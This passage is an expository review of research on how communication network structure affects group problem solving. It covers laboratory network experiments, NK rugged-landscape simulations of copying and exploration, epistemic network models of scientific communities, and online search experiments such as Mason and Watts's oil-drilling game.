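Snadowsky's experiments in the early 1970s avoided part of this difficulty by assigning leaders. His four-person groups worked on symbols or arithmetic in a wheel or an all-channel network. He told some leaders to give orders and others to encourage discussion, and he gave the groups a separate period to get organized. According to Hiltz, the all-channel groups took longer to organize, but the two networks were equally efficient once the groups were at work. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion took less time than those whose leaders gave orders. Their members also tended to be more satisfied, regardless of network or task.

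### Practice, incentives and changes of network

Burgess argued that groups in earlier experiments had too little practice and too little reason to hurry. Nobody before him had given a group more than 60 trials, and his groups needed several hundred to reach a steady rate. He rewarded fast groups by letting them leave sooner, and punished errors by sounding a loud buzzer and locking the controls for 15 seconds. The difference between wheel and circle was largest in groups still learning without these incentives, smaller in groups learning with them, and smaller still in groups that had reached a steady rate without them. Groups that had reached a steady rate with incentives showed no difference.

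However, Burgess used only simple problems, as Hiltz points out. His experiment shows that practice eliminates the wheel's lead on easy problems, but we cannot infer that it would also eliminate the circle's lead on hard ones. The closest evidence comes from Shaw and Gerald Rothschild, who in 1956 had groups solve two arithmetic problems a day for ten days in a wheel, a slash or an all-channel network. Times, message counts and satisfaction all improved with practice, and satisfaction was highest in the all-channel network and lowest in the wheel. But twenty problems are far fewer than even Burgess's wheel groups needed to reach a steady rate on symbol problems.

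Other researchers, including Flament, moved groups from one network to another. Flament's groups began by choosing their own hub and working in a highly centralized network. Some then kept both the network and the hub, while others had to replace the hub with an outer member, move to a less centralized network, or do both. Flament noticed that people in new positions confused the old way of working with the new one. Since every group had started in a centralized network, some of the poor performance he found in less centralized ones may have resulted from the change.

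*Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962) summarizes a series of studies that used Leavitt's procedure. Cohen compared groups that switched between wheel and circle networks with groups that kept the same network, and followed them up to the sixtieth problem. Groups kept learning for longer than earlier, shorter experiments had shown, and groups in identical networks differed in efficiency, organization and satisfaction depending on which network they had used before. Those that tried harder to understand their network and cut out redundant planning developed more efficient methods. The results of comparing two networks therefore also depend on what the groups have already learned.

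### How much of the contrast survives

The contrast between simple and complex pooling tasks is fairly reliable for small groups of beginners, which is unusual in this field. Shane quotes a 1969 review in which Collins and Raven found it almost impossible to generalize about any variable without contradicting some study. The evidence is much weaker for experienced groups. Burgess found that the wheel had no lead among them on simple problems, and Snadowsky's results suggest that the all-channel network loses its lead on complex ones once groups have organized, although his groups had only four members.

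The laboratory also made it unusually hard for groups to get organized. Hiltz notes that the early groups were not told what their network looked like, had no appointed leader and could not send one message to everybody at once. Most working groups have at least some of the advantages these groups lacked, so the experiments probably exaggerate the differences that come from getting organized. This reasoning does not extend to saturation, because experience does not by itself reduce the number of messages that a problem requires. If a problem sends 16 messages to the person at the hub, that person has to read them however well everyone knows their role, unless the outer members learn to do more of the work before they write.

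## Simulations of search on rugged landscapes

The laboratory experiments used pooling tasks. In search tasks, everyone may settle on the same mediocre solution while much better ones exist, a danger Leavitt's groups did not face. Much of the theory about this danger comes from computer simulations in which simple programs, called agents, search an artificial landscape and copy solutions from each other.

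### The NK model

Most of these simulations use the NK model, which Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, applied to the way antibodies improve during an immune response. A solution consists of N choices. In the simplest version each choice has two options, written 0 and 1, so there are 2^N solutions. Each choice makes a contribution between 0 and 1, which depends on the choice itself and on K others. The value of the solution is the mean of the contributions:

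value = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The computer draws the contributions at random before the search begins and keeps them fixed. It draws 2^(K+1) contributions for each choice, one for every combination of the K + 1 choices that affect it. With N = 20 and K = 5, it draws 1,280 random numbers (20 × 64), which determine the values of more than a million solutions. Kauffman and Weinberger used random numbers because they assumed that the interactions between the parts of a protein were too complicated to describe one by one, but that a model could still capture their statistical pattern.

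An invented example with three choices shows how K creates false peaks. A café owner chooses between a short menu (0) and a long one (1), low prices (0) and high ones (1), and counter service (0) and table service (1). With K = 0, each choice contributes the same amount whatever the other two are. Suppose the contributions are 0.2 for a short menu and 0.5 for a long one, 0.4 for low prices and 0.7 for high ones, and 0.3 for counter service and 0.9 for table service. With K = 2, each contribution depends on all three choices, so every row of the table needs its own three contributions.

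| Menu, prices, service | Contributions, K = 0 | Value, K = 0 | Contributions, K = 2 | Value, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 001 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 010 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 011 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.50 |
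| 110 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 111 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.80 |

A climber changes one choice at a time and keeps the change only if the value rises. With K = 0, changing any 0 to a 1 raises the value, so every climber ends at 111.

With K = 2, suppose the owner starts at 010, with a short menu, high prices and counter service, worth 0.50. A longer menu would reduce the value to 0.40 and table service would reduce it to 0.30, but cutting prices would raise it to 0.60, so the owner does that. The café is now a snack bar at 000, where changing any one choice would reduce its value. The owner will never reach the full restaurant at 111, worth 0.80, because that would require changing all three choices at once or accepting worse results on the way.

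Always taking the largest improvement can still leave the café owner stuck. From 100, worth 0.30, all three changes are improvements, but the largest leads to 000, where no single change is an improvement. If the owner switches to table service instead, the café reaches 101, and from there the only improvement is to 111.

Three choices also give two peaks on average when K has its largest possible value, N − 1. Changing one choice then gives every choice a new random contribution, so the values of neighbouring solutions are unrelated. A solution is a peak if it is the best of N + 1 solutions, itself and its N neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks among all 2^N solutions is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), which is 2 for N = 3 and about 50,000 for N = 20. When K = 0, there is only one peak, however large N is.

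Real problems lie between these extremes. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) used published maps of companies' activities and product designs, in which each element depended on an average of between 1.4 and 6.8 others. They also found that K is an incomplete measure of ruggedness. When they changed the pattern of dependencies but kept the number constant, the number of peaks changed by more than a factor of ten. Most models assign dependencies at random, but those in real organizations and products follow patterns. For example, a few central decisions may affect many others.

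### Learning rates and starting points

In March's model, each correct belief counts separately, so the landscape has no false peaks. Organizations still lose accuracy when they learn too fast. Nobody in the model can test a belief against reality, so a true belief is lost for good once the last person who holds it adopts a mistaken official view.

March also tried mixing fast and slow learners. At the same average learning speed, the mixed population ended with more accurate beliefs than a uniform one. The slow learners contributed most of the useful variety, but the fast learners knew more until everyone's beliefs converged. An individual therefore has little reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs people who do. Replacing some members with newcomers had a similar benefit when people learned fast. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their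 knowledge was less likely to be in the code already.

*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied the landscape model to whole organizations. When there are several peaks, an organization's form at its founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the organization finds. In the café example with K = 2, climbers that always take the largest improvement end at 000 from four of the eight starting points and at 111 from the other four.

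On a rugged landscape, a group can benefit from having its members start in different places, because they climb different hills and the group only has to recognize which member ended up highest. Links between members spread the best solution found so far, but they can also lead members to abandon their own climbs too early.

### Lazer and Friedman's model

Lazer and Friedman (2005), in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, put a communication network on a rugged landscape to study this trade-off. They published the full study in 2007 as *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. It has 100 agents and landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5, as well as smooth landscapes for comparison. Each agent starts with a random solution, and in every round it does the following:

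1. It looks at the solutions of all the agents it is linked to. If the best of these is better than its own, it copies that solution completely.
2. If none is better, it changes one randomly chosen element of its own solution and keeps the change only if the value rises.

An agent thus explores only when it finds nothing worth copying. Lazer and Friedman compared a line of agents, a fully connected network, and networks in between. With 100 agents, the average path length is about 34 links in the line and 1 in the fully connected network.

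On a smooth landscape, every network eventually reaches the top, and the well-connected group gets there sooner because everyone benefits from each improvement immediately. Copying does no long-term harm, because a better solution is always higher up the same hill.

Lazer and Friedman simulated search on a rugged landscape and found that agents in well-connected networks, which spread information more efficiently, did better in the short run than agents in poorly connected networks but worse in the long run. Increasing the speed at which information moved through a network had the same effect.

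### Why the well-connected group stops exploring

The fully connected group loses its variety of solutions quickly. Suppose that all 100 agents act at the same time. In the first round, only the agent with the best starting solution explores by trying a change, because it has no better solution to copy. The other 99 abandon their own solutions and copy that agent's. On a line, an agent explores if its solution is better than those of its neighbours. The probability of this is one in three, or one in two for the agents at the ends, who have only one neighbour. About 34 of the 100 agents therefore explore in the first round, each working on a different solution.

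From the second round onwards, nearly everyone in the fully connected group is exploring too, but they are all trying to improve the same solution. With 100 attempts and 20 possible changes, the probability that the group misses any particular change is (19/20)^100, or about 0.6%. The group therefore tests almost every change in one round, copies the best result in the next, and repeats this until no single change helps. A lone agent that always took the largest improvement would follow nearly the same path, but more slowly. Once the group reaches a peak, all 100 agents keep trying and rejecting the same 20 changes.

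On the line network, a solution takes 99 rounds to spread from one end to the other, so distant agents have time to climb other hills. Agents on the line also end up with similar solutions, but by then they have compared many more peaks.

The café example shows the same effect with only two owners. One is at 000, worth 0.60, and the other is at 100, worth 0.30. There are three cases:

- If they are linked from the start, the second owner copies the first immediately. Both are stuck at 0.60.
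- If they are never linked, the second owner tries changes at random, and all three possible changes are improvements. From 101, the owner is certain to reach 111. From 110, there is an even chance of reaching 111 or of going through 010 to 000. The third possibility is to move straight to 000. The probability of reaching 111 is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the second owner ends with 0.70 on average. Counting the first owner's 0.60, the average for the pair is 0.65.
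- If they are linked only after the second owner has finished searching, the first can copy whatever the second has found. Both end with 0.70 on average.

A late link works best here, followed by isolation and then a link from the start. An early link does harm because it ends the second owner's search. A late link avoids this because the search is already over.

### Semi-isolated subgroups

Most organizations cannot wait for everyone to finish before allowing communication, but they can divide people into groups with many links within each group and few between groups. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) tested this arrangement in a simulation, later published as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010). The simulation adapted March's model by removing the official code, so that people learned directly from each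 other.

Each person has beliefs about 100 facts and belongs to a subgroup of seven. Beliefs are scored in sets of five. A set earns five points if all five beliefs are correct and nothing otherwise, so the maximum score is 100. In each round, people find the majority belief on each fact among their contacts who score higher than they do, and adopt each of these beliefs with a probability of 0.3. Nobody tries out a new belief.

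Fang and colleagues varied the share of links that they redirected at random to people in other subgroups. Average results over 100 runs were best when this share was about 10%. With more links between subgroups, learning was faster but the final score was lower. When everyone was linked to everyone, the average score was only about 36.7. Nearly isolated subgroups learned slowly, and their final scores were low and varied widely from run to run. Completely isolated subgroups scored close to zero.

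A loss of variety again explains the decline with many links. Differences between people disappeared quickly in the well-connected organizations, and the model has no way to create new ones. The nearly isolated subgroups kept their differences for a long time but benefited little, because superior beliefs could not easily spread between them.

Each of a person's beliefs has a one in three chance of being correct at the start, so the chance that all five beliefs in a set are correct is 1/243. With 280 people, the number given in the paper's text (its appendix gives 1,000), only about one person in the organization starts with any particular set correct. A subgroup of seven has, on average, fewer than one of the 20 sets correct among all its members, and if it is cut off, it will never learn the rest.

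The majority rule probably also hurts the fully connected organization. Each person in it sees everyone with a higher score, but most of those people earned their points on other sets, so their random beliefs about a given set can outvote the one person who has it right. In a subgroup of seven, that person may be the only one with any points, and then the others copy the set intact. Once several people have it, a few outside links are enough to spread it to other subgroups.

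These results seem to conflict with those of Lazer and Friedman, who found that networks with the longest paths performed best in the long run. A plausible explanation is that Lazer and Friedman's agents can improve their solutions alone, so a period of isolation produces improvements they can later share. In the model of Fang and colleagues, people can only recombine what others already believe, so isolation preserves variety without adding to it. The number of links a group needs therefore depends partly on how well its members can search by themselves.

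The comparison also shows that average path length does not fully describe a network. When a tenth of the links lead to random places, most links are still inside subgroups, yet the distance between any two people is short. Such a network, which researchers call a small world, is efficient by the usual definition, but its subgroups are still separate enough to develop different beliefs for a while. Fang and colleagues found good results over a broad range of shares, not only at 10%, and the best share presumably depends on the size of the subgroups and the difficulty of the problem.

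### Which assumptions carry the result

In Lazer and Friedman's model, a group can get stuck on a poor solution because its members copy those who are doing better, even if nobody is lazy, afraid to disagree or misinformed. Better motivation and clearer messages might therefore not prevent this. But the model does not establish whether people follow such a rule, which only experiments with people can show. Nor does it establish how rugged a particular real problem is, or whether a group has enough time for the slower network to catch up.

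The size of the differences between networks also depends on the scale. Modeling Commons' *Problem Solving in Networks*, a public version of the model programmed by Joshua Becker, can divide each value by that of the highest peak and raise the result to the eighth power. A solution 90% as good as the best then scores 0.43. The ranking of solutions stays the same, so the agents search exactly as before, but differences near the top look much larger. The gap between two networks' scores therefore doesn't match the gap in the quality of their solutions.

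The agents' small steps matter more. If an agent with 20 choices could change either one or two at a time, it would have 210 alternatives to consider instead of 20. At the largest K, the expected number of solutions where it could get stuck would fall from about 50,000 to 2^20/211, or about 5,000. With up to three changes, it would be fewer than 800. Larger steps give the agent many more alternatives to test, but they make it less dependent on others to escape a false peak.

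Agents can also escape a local peak if they sometimes accept a worse solution. In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) simulated agents that searched alone on landscapes with 12 choices. On rugged landscapes, agents that accepted only improvements soon got stuck, while those that accepted a small loss with a probability of 5% kept climbing slowly and ended up higher. On smooth landscapes, accepting losses lowered performance. Random errors in judging solutions had much the same effect as accepting losses on purpose. A fully connected group of such agents could leave the first peak it reached, so converging early would probably hurt it less. In Lazer and Friedman's basic model, by contrast, every agent knows exactly how good each solution is and never accepts a worse one.

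Probably the most important assumption is that agents copy before they explore. An agent abandons its own solution whenever a neighbour has a better one, even if the difference is tiny and its own solution was still improving quickly. It also copies the whole solution, so it keeps none of its own work. Under this rule, each additional link makes an agent more likely to copy instead of exploring, which is why the number of links has such a strong effect. Agents that looked at their neighbours' solutions only after their own search had stalled would still explore in a fully connected network, and other models have used different rules of this kind.

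## What members do with their links

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied the best solution they could see, but real people have other options. Someone who sees five colleagues' plans for a road trip can copy the shortest one, copy the most common one, or ask a colleague how to improve their own. In simulations, changing this behaviour changes how the same networks rank.

### Copying the best solution or the most common one

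Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared two copying rules on the same landscapes. Their 100 agents searched NK landscapes with N = 15, either smooth (K = 0) or rugged (K = 7), for 200 rounds. In each round, an agent did the following:

1. It looked at the solutions of a few randomly chosen contacts, three in some runs and nine in others.
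2. Under the "best member" rule, it picked the best of these solutions. Under the "conformity" rule, it picked the most common one, or none if all were equally common.
3. If the solution it had picked was better than its own, it switched.
4. Otherwise it tried to improve its own solution by a single change, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did.

Conformity here means that an agent uses popularity to choose which solution to consider, but never accepts a worse solution just because others have it.

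The two rules lead to very different amounts of exploration. In the first round in a fully connected network, an agent that looks at the best of three others explores only if its own solution beats all three. The chance of that is one in four, so about 25 of the 100 agents explore. With nine contacts, about ten do. Under conformity nearly all agents explore, because there are 32,768 possible solutions and randomly chosen contacts hardly ever share one at the start.

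Conformity also slows the spread of a new solution. Suppose that 10 of the 100 agents hold the best solution found so far, and another agent looks at three contacts. Under the best-member rule, at least one of the three must hold the solution, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Under conformity, at least two must hold it, which has a probability of about 3%. Once half the group holds the solution, the probabilities are 88% and 50%. Under conformity, a solution therefore spreads slowly while it is rare and fairly fast once it is common, and agents that have not yet adopted it keep exploring.

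On rugged landscapes, fully connected groups that copied the best member were ahead early, but they soon converged on one solution and got stuck. Conformity with three contacts gave the best final results. It beat agents who never communicated, so its success came from spreading good solutions as well as from exploring. Under both rules, looking at three contacts worked better in the long run than looking at nine. On the smooth landscape, every group reached the top, and those that copied the best member got there first.

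Barkoczi and Galesic then repeated the comparison in ten networks. One was fully connected, and in another each agent was linked only to its 19 nearest neighbours. The other eight came from an experiment by Mason and Watts, who built each one by rearranging the links of a random network to maximize or minimize one property, such as how often an agent's contacts are linked to each other. Agents had 19 links in every network except the fully connected one, so most of the differences came from how the links were arranged, not how many there were.

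Inefficient networks did better under the best-member rule, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but efficient networks did better under conformity. The correlation between a network's diameter (the distance between its two most distant members) and its agents' final performance was 0.83 under the first rule and −0.77 under the second. The correlations come from only ten networks, some with the same diameter, but the reversal is clear.

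A group needs both to find good solutions and to spread them. When agents copy the best, solutions already spread quickly, so a slow network helps by giving the group time to explore. When agents conform, they already explore a lot, so a slow network mainly delays the spread of good solutions. Hemmatian and colleagues generalize that groups do best when either the network or the learning rule favors exploration and the other favors spreading solutions. But conformity gave better final results than copying the best in all ten networks, so a group that can change how its members copy may gain more from that than from changing who talks to whom.

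Agents can also copy less selectively without considering popularity. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) adapted Lazer and Friedman's model so that agents copied a randomly chosen neighbour who was doing better than they were, instead of the best one. These groups were slower than groups that copied the best neighbour, but usually ended with higher scores. As networks became denser, final scores dropped sharply in the groups that copied the best neighbour but stayed high in the others.

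The "better" groups won under every combination of settings that Wu tried when agents copied every second round or less often, but not always when they copied every round. Agents need time to improve their current solution before they look at others' again. Otherwise, everyone may switch to a solution that improved quickly and abandon one with more potential.

In mixed groups, members who copied the best performer scored higher than the others early on and the same by the end. As with March's slow learners, the group needs some members to do what does not benefit them individually.

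### Copying a solution or asking for advice

In all these models, an agent learns from others only by copying a solution they have already found. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, added collaboration as a second use of a link. The café owner who is stuck with a snack bar worth 0.60 can copy another café's whole plan, or collaborate by asking someone else what they would change at the snack bar. A person with restaurant experience may see that the menu, prices and service should all change together.

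The simulation has 16 agents on a map of 100 by 100 cells, each a possible solution. Each agent and each cell has one of 100 skills, assigned at random. The agents take turns, and on its turn an agent does the following:

1. It sees the heights of the eight cells next to it and of any cell within a distance of six that matches its own skill.
2. With probability p, it collaborates. It then also sees the cells within a distance of six of its own position that match its network neighbours' skills.
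3. Otherwise, it copies. It then also sees the cells where its network neighbours are standing, however far away they are.
4. It moves to the highest cell it can see, or stays where it is if none is higher.

A run ends after a round in which nobody moves.

Away from the edge of the map, 104 cells are within a distance of six of an agent but not adjacent, and about one of them matches any given skill. An agent working alone therefore sees about nine alternatives: the eight adjacent cells and about one other. Asking two neighbours on a line raises this to about 11, and asking all 15 others in a fully connected network raises it to about 23. The extra alternatives from collaboration help an agent escape low peaks, as larger steps do on an NK landscape.

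Akçakır and colleagues first tested fully connected groups on rugged landscapes. When agents only copied, the group's best solution was worse than the best one found by 16 isolated agents, because the isolated agents explored more of the landscape. But copying raised the average, since everyone ended up with the best solution anyone had found. Groups that always or mostly collaborated found better solutions than isolated agents did. If they never copied, though, the weaker members fell further behind. A little copying was enough to raise the average in the long run.

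In the same study, when agents only copied, a line network did better than a fully connected one on both the best and the average solution. When agents only collaborated, the fully connected network did better on both. Adding random links to the line gradually lowered the average solution quality when agents copied and raised it when they collaborated.

Groups can also collaborate first and copy later. In another set of runs, agents collaborated for k rounds and then copied for the remaining 10 − k. If they collaborated for even one round, the fully connected network beat the line on both measures. A single round of copying at the end gave everyone in the fully connected network the best solution, but on the line a late start left too little time for it to reach everyone. If the agents never switched to copying, the average dropped. This schedule delays copying without removing any links,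 so the group avoids early agreement and can still spread its final result quickly.

The model makes collaboration easier than it usually is. Asking for advice carries no penalty, the advice is immediate and always correct, and an agent can consult 15 others in a single turn. When Akçakır and colleagues limited the number of contacts an agent could consult, collaboration and dense networks became less valuable, but the main result held. Collaboration also depends on agents having different skills. If all 16 agents had the same skill, advice would reveal no new cells, and links would be useful only for copying.

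### When a group gives up on the better theory

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about a problem without false peaks. Researchers choose between a well-understood treatment and a new one that may be better or worse, and they learn about the new one only if somebody uses it. Zollman illustrated the danger of this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with an example of four researchers. The new treatment is better, but only two of them, C and D, think so, and only they test it. Both get misleading results, each with a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

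| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Tests it? | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | No | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | No | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | Yes | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | Yes | 0.46 |

Each result divides the odds in favour of the new treatment by 1.5. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94, and two results reduce them to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. All four members then prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the mistake is never corrected. If D had seen only their own result, their belief would have been about 0.56, and they would have carried on testing. The probability that both results are misleading is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

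Zollman simulated groups in a loop, in a fully connected network, and in a loop with one member linked to everyone. Groups in the loop settled on the better treatment most often and fully connected groups least often, but fully connected groups were much faster. In a survey of all networks with up to six members, density predicted reliability better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable six-member networks were trees. Inequality in the number of links had no clear effect, so the problem was the amount of contact rather than the influence of a central person.

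*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) replied that this happens only when learning is very difficult. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. With such a small difference, nearly half of these batches of 1,000 make the new treatment look worse. If it worked 52.5% of the time, only about one batch in twenty would.

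Reruns of the simulation covered a wide range of settings. For ten researchers, the loop's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when there were more researchers or when they collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the loop found the better treatment in every run and the fully connected network did so in 99.12% of runs, but the loop took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

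Zollman wrote in a footnote that the order of the three networks was the same for all settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, so the footnote may be strictly true, but a difference too small to detect is no reason to restrict communication. The benefit of all the extra time is also small in the original setting, at one more successful treatment per thousand patients. The effect can still matter when the difference between treatments is larger and each round produces very little data.

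Sharing less data also seems perverse when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers should instead keep testing both options for longer, or agree on how much evidence they need before giving one up. They report that Zollman found in 2010 that stronger initial beliefs could also keep researchers from abandoning a theory. In a related model he published with Kummerfeld, loops did better than fully connected networks when agents seldom tried the option they thought worse, but fully connected networks did better when agents tried it often. Barkoczi and Galesic found the same kind of reversal on rugged landscapes.

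The two sides no longer disagree much. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity of opinion helps only on difficult problems, and that sparse networks preserve it but slow the group down.

### Which information members share

Researchers can tell each other what a theory predicts or how much they believe it. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, compared these two kinds of message in a simulation of the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. The phlogiston theory predicted that a solid would get lighter when it burned, and the oxygen theory predicted that it would get heavier. Eight agents observed the uptake of gas and eight observed the change in weight, which in the simulation was an increase. When agents shared only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers came to favour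 phlogiston and the weight observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. The gas observers needed to know which theory the weight observers supported, and they might not have learned this from more links if agents had still shared only predictions.

Members may also withhold information. Wang, Civilini and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing*, studied a pooling task in which five people estimate the proportions of coloured balls in a box. All draw the same number of balls and can send their results to all their neighbours, but sending lowers their payoff for each neighbour they have. People who send nothing still receive what others send. After each round, one person imitates a neighbour, usually a successful one, so withholding can spread.

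The expected error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of draws it is based on. If everyone shares, each person in an all-channel network has five sets of draws and a fifth of the error they would have alone. Each person in a circle has three sets and a third of the error they would have alone. The all-channel network is therefore the best of the 21 connected five-person networks when sharing is guaranteed. But when sharing is optional, people share less in the all-channel network than in any other, and the circle has the smallest average error. Sharing removes four-fifths of the error in the all-channel network and two-thirds in the circle, so the circle does better if its members share more than 1.2 times as often.

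### What to know before choosing a network

The models suggest questions to ask about a group before deciding how to connect it. The table shows which answers favour fewer links and which favour more, other things being equal.

| Question | Fewer links | More links |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is the problem? | Many false peaks, or options that are hard to tell apart | One peak, or a clear difference between options |
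| How do members copy? | They take the best solution they see | They take the most common solution, if it beats their own |
| How often do they copy? | Constantly | After long periods of independent work |
| What do they ask for? | Finished solutions | Advice from people with different skills |
| Do they share willingly? | No, because sharing has a cost | Yes |
| How much time is there? | Plenty | Little |

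How many links a team should have depends first on how hard the problem is. If the problem is easy, most networks will reach the right answer, and more links will usually get the group there sooner. If it is hard, other considerations may conflict. For a team under time pressure whose members copy the best solution, the time pressure is a reason to add links and the copying is a reason to remove them, and there is no general formula for weighing the two. The choice also depends on whether the team's best solution or its average one matters more.

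How members copy is harder to find out. Barkoczi and Galesic noticed that participants in Mason and Watts's experiment were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, which looks more like conformity than copying the best solution. But Barkoczi and Galesic did not know exactly which rules those participants followed. Akçakır and colleagues consider it an open question when people copy and when they collaborate.

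## Online experiments on collective search

Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts that, on a rugged landscape, a group with short communication paths will lead at first and fall behind later. Several experiments have tested this by giving groups of people a search task on a fixed network. The two main experiments reached opposite conclusions, and they differ in so many ways that the reason is not obvious.

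### Guessing numbers

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers. A hidden function turned each guess into a score, so groups had to find the function's peaks by trial and error. People could see their own guesses and scores and those of their network neighbours.

In one experiment, the function had two equally good solutions, but members of a group tended to gather around the same one. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that the group's solution is better than the alternatives.

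Further experiments varied the shape of the function. Fully connected groups did best when it had a single peak, as the simulations predict for smooth landscapes, while groups in small-world networks did best when it had several. *Learning along with others* (2013), a later review from the same laboratory, reports that networks that preserve local neighbourhoods generally do better as the best solution becomes harder to find.

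These results support the idea that harder problems need less contact, but they do not show that the slowest network is best. Small-world networks, which have mostly local links but still fairly short paths, also did best in the model of Fang and colleagues.

### Drilling for oil

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the prediction on a larger scale in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose a location at the same time and received its score. They then saw their three neighbours' choices and scores. The map had one highest peak and many lower ones, and people earned money based on their total score across all 15 rounds.

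Mason and Watts compared eight networks of 16 people. Each person had three links, so every network had 24 links and a density of 0.2, and only the arrangement of the links differed. The average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. The lower figure is the smallest possible with three links each. A person's three neighbours have at most six other neighbours between them, so at least six of the other 15 people are three or more steps away. The distances from one person to the others therefore add up to at least 3 + 12 + 18 = 33, and 33/15 = 2.2.

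Groups did better than people searching alone because good locations spread through the network. Groups in networks with short paths did better than groups in networks with long paths, even though the landscape had the kind of false peaks that should have favoured long paths.

Mason and Watts attributed this to how people chose between exploring and using a known location. That choice depended on the network, strategic considerations and how much the peaks differed in value. As *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* summarizes their account, people copied only partially and imprecisely, which kept the group varied enough for fast spreading to remain useful. By contrast, Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied a better neighbour exactly. On a map where nearby points tend to have similar values, someone who drills close to a neighbour's well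 is both copying and exploring, because the new point may be higher on the same peak.

The strategic considerations arise because trying a new point puts a player at a disadvantage, while the benefits go partly to others. Individuals do better by exploiting solutions that someone has already found, but the group does better if they explore. Mason (2011) called this a social dilemma in a talk about the game.

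An invented example shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose that four neighbours all know a location worth 60 points a round and have ten rounds left. A new location has a 5% chance of being worth 95 and is otherwise worth 30. Someone who stays collects 600 points. Someone who tries one new location and then uses the better of the two collects an average of about 33 points in the first round and 61.75 in each of the other nine, or about 589 in total. The explorer therefore loses about 11 points on average, while the other three together gain about 47 because they can move to the new location in the next round if it is good, so each of the four would prefer somebody else to explore.

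The choices people made are consistent with this. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* re-analyses 232 of the human games and counts a choice as copying if it was within three cells of a point that a neighbour had chosen in the previous round. By this measure, people copied in 54% of their choices after the first round. The true share was probably lower, because the measure also counts people who stayed where a neighbour had joined them. People who copied more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Copying may not have caused the higher scores, though, because someone who finds a good point attracts neighbours and then has a reason to stay near it, which the measure counts as copying.

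Members of each group moved closer together but did not converge completely. The average distance between two members' choices fell from 43 cells in the first round to 10 in the last. Two points chosen at random would be about 52 cells apart on average. In a fully connected group of Lazer and Friedman's agents, almost all this variety would have disappeared after one round.

### Two hundred games or eight networks

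The re-analysis covers 232 games from 29 sessions, each with one game on each of the eight networks. The average score per person per round was 4.65 points lower for every additional link of average path length. This implies a difference of about 7.8 points between the networks with the shortest and longest average path lengths.

This slope is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold if each of the 232 games counts as one observation, but not if each of the eight network averages does. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* gives p = 0.010 for the games and p = 0.082 for the averages, with the same slope in both cases. From the published standard errors, we calculate 95% confidence intervals of about −8.2 to −1.1 for the games and about −10.1 to 0.8 for the averages.

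The second calculation is the better guide to whether short paths help in general. If some feature other than path length slows a network down, it affects all 29 games on that network, so counting those games separately overstates the evidence about path length. The eight networks also rank in much the same order by diameter and by clustering (how often a person's neighbours are neighbours of each other). The effect could therefore come from clustering, for example because people whose neighbours all know each other keep hearing about the same points.

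Unequal positions in the network could also affect performance. Mason reported that decentralized networks were best for the group, and that people in the best position in a hierarchy did only about as well as the average member of a decentralized network. Since everyone in the game had three neighbours, Freeman's centralization index based on the number of links is 0 for all of these networks. The hierarchy must therefore come from another difference between positions, such as a few people being on most of the routes between the others.

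The weaker result still does not support the simulation's prediction. Even the wider interval excludes a benefit of one point or more per link from long paths. The experiment is therefore better evidence that long paths did not help in this game than that short paths generally help.

### The data science competitions

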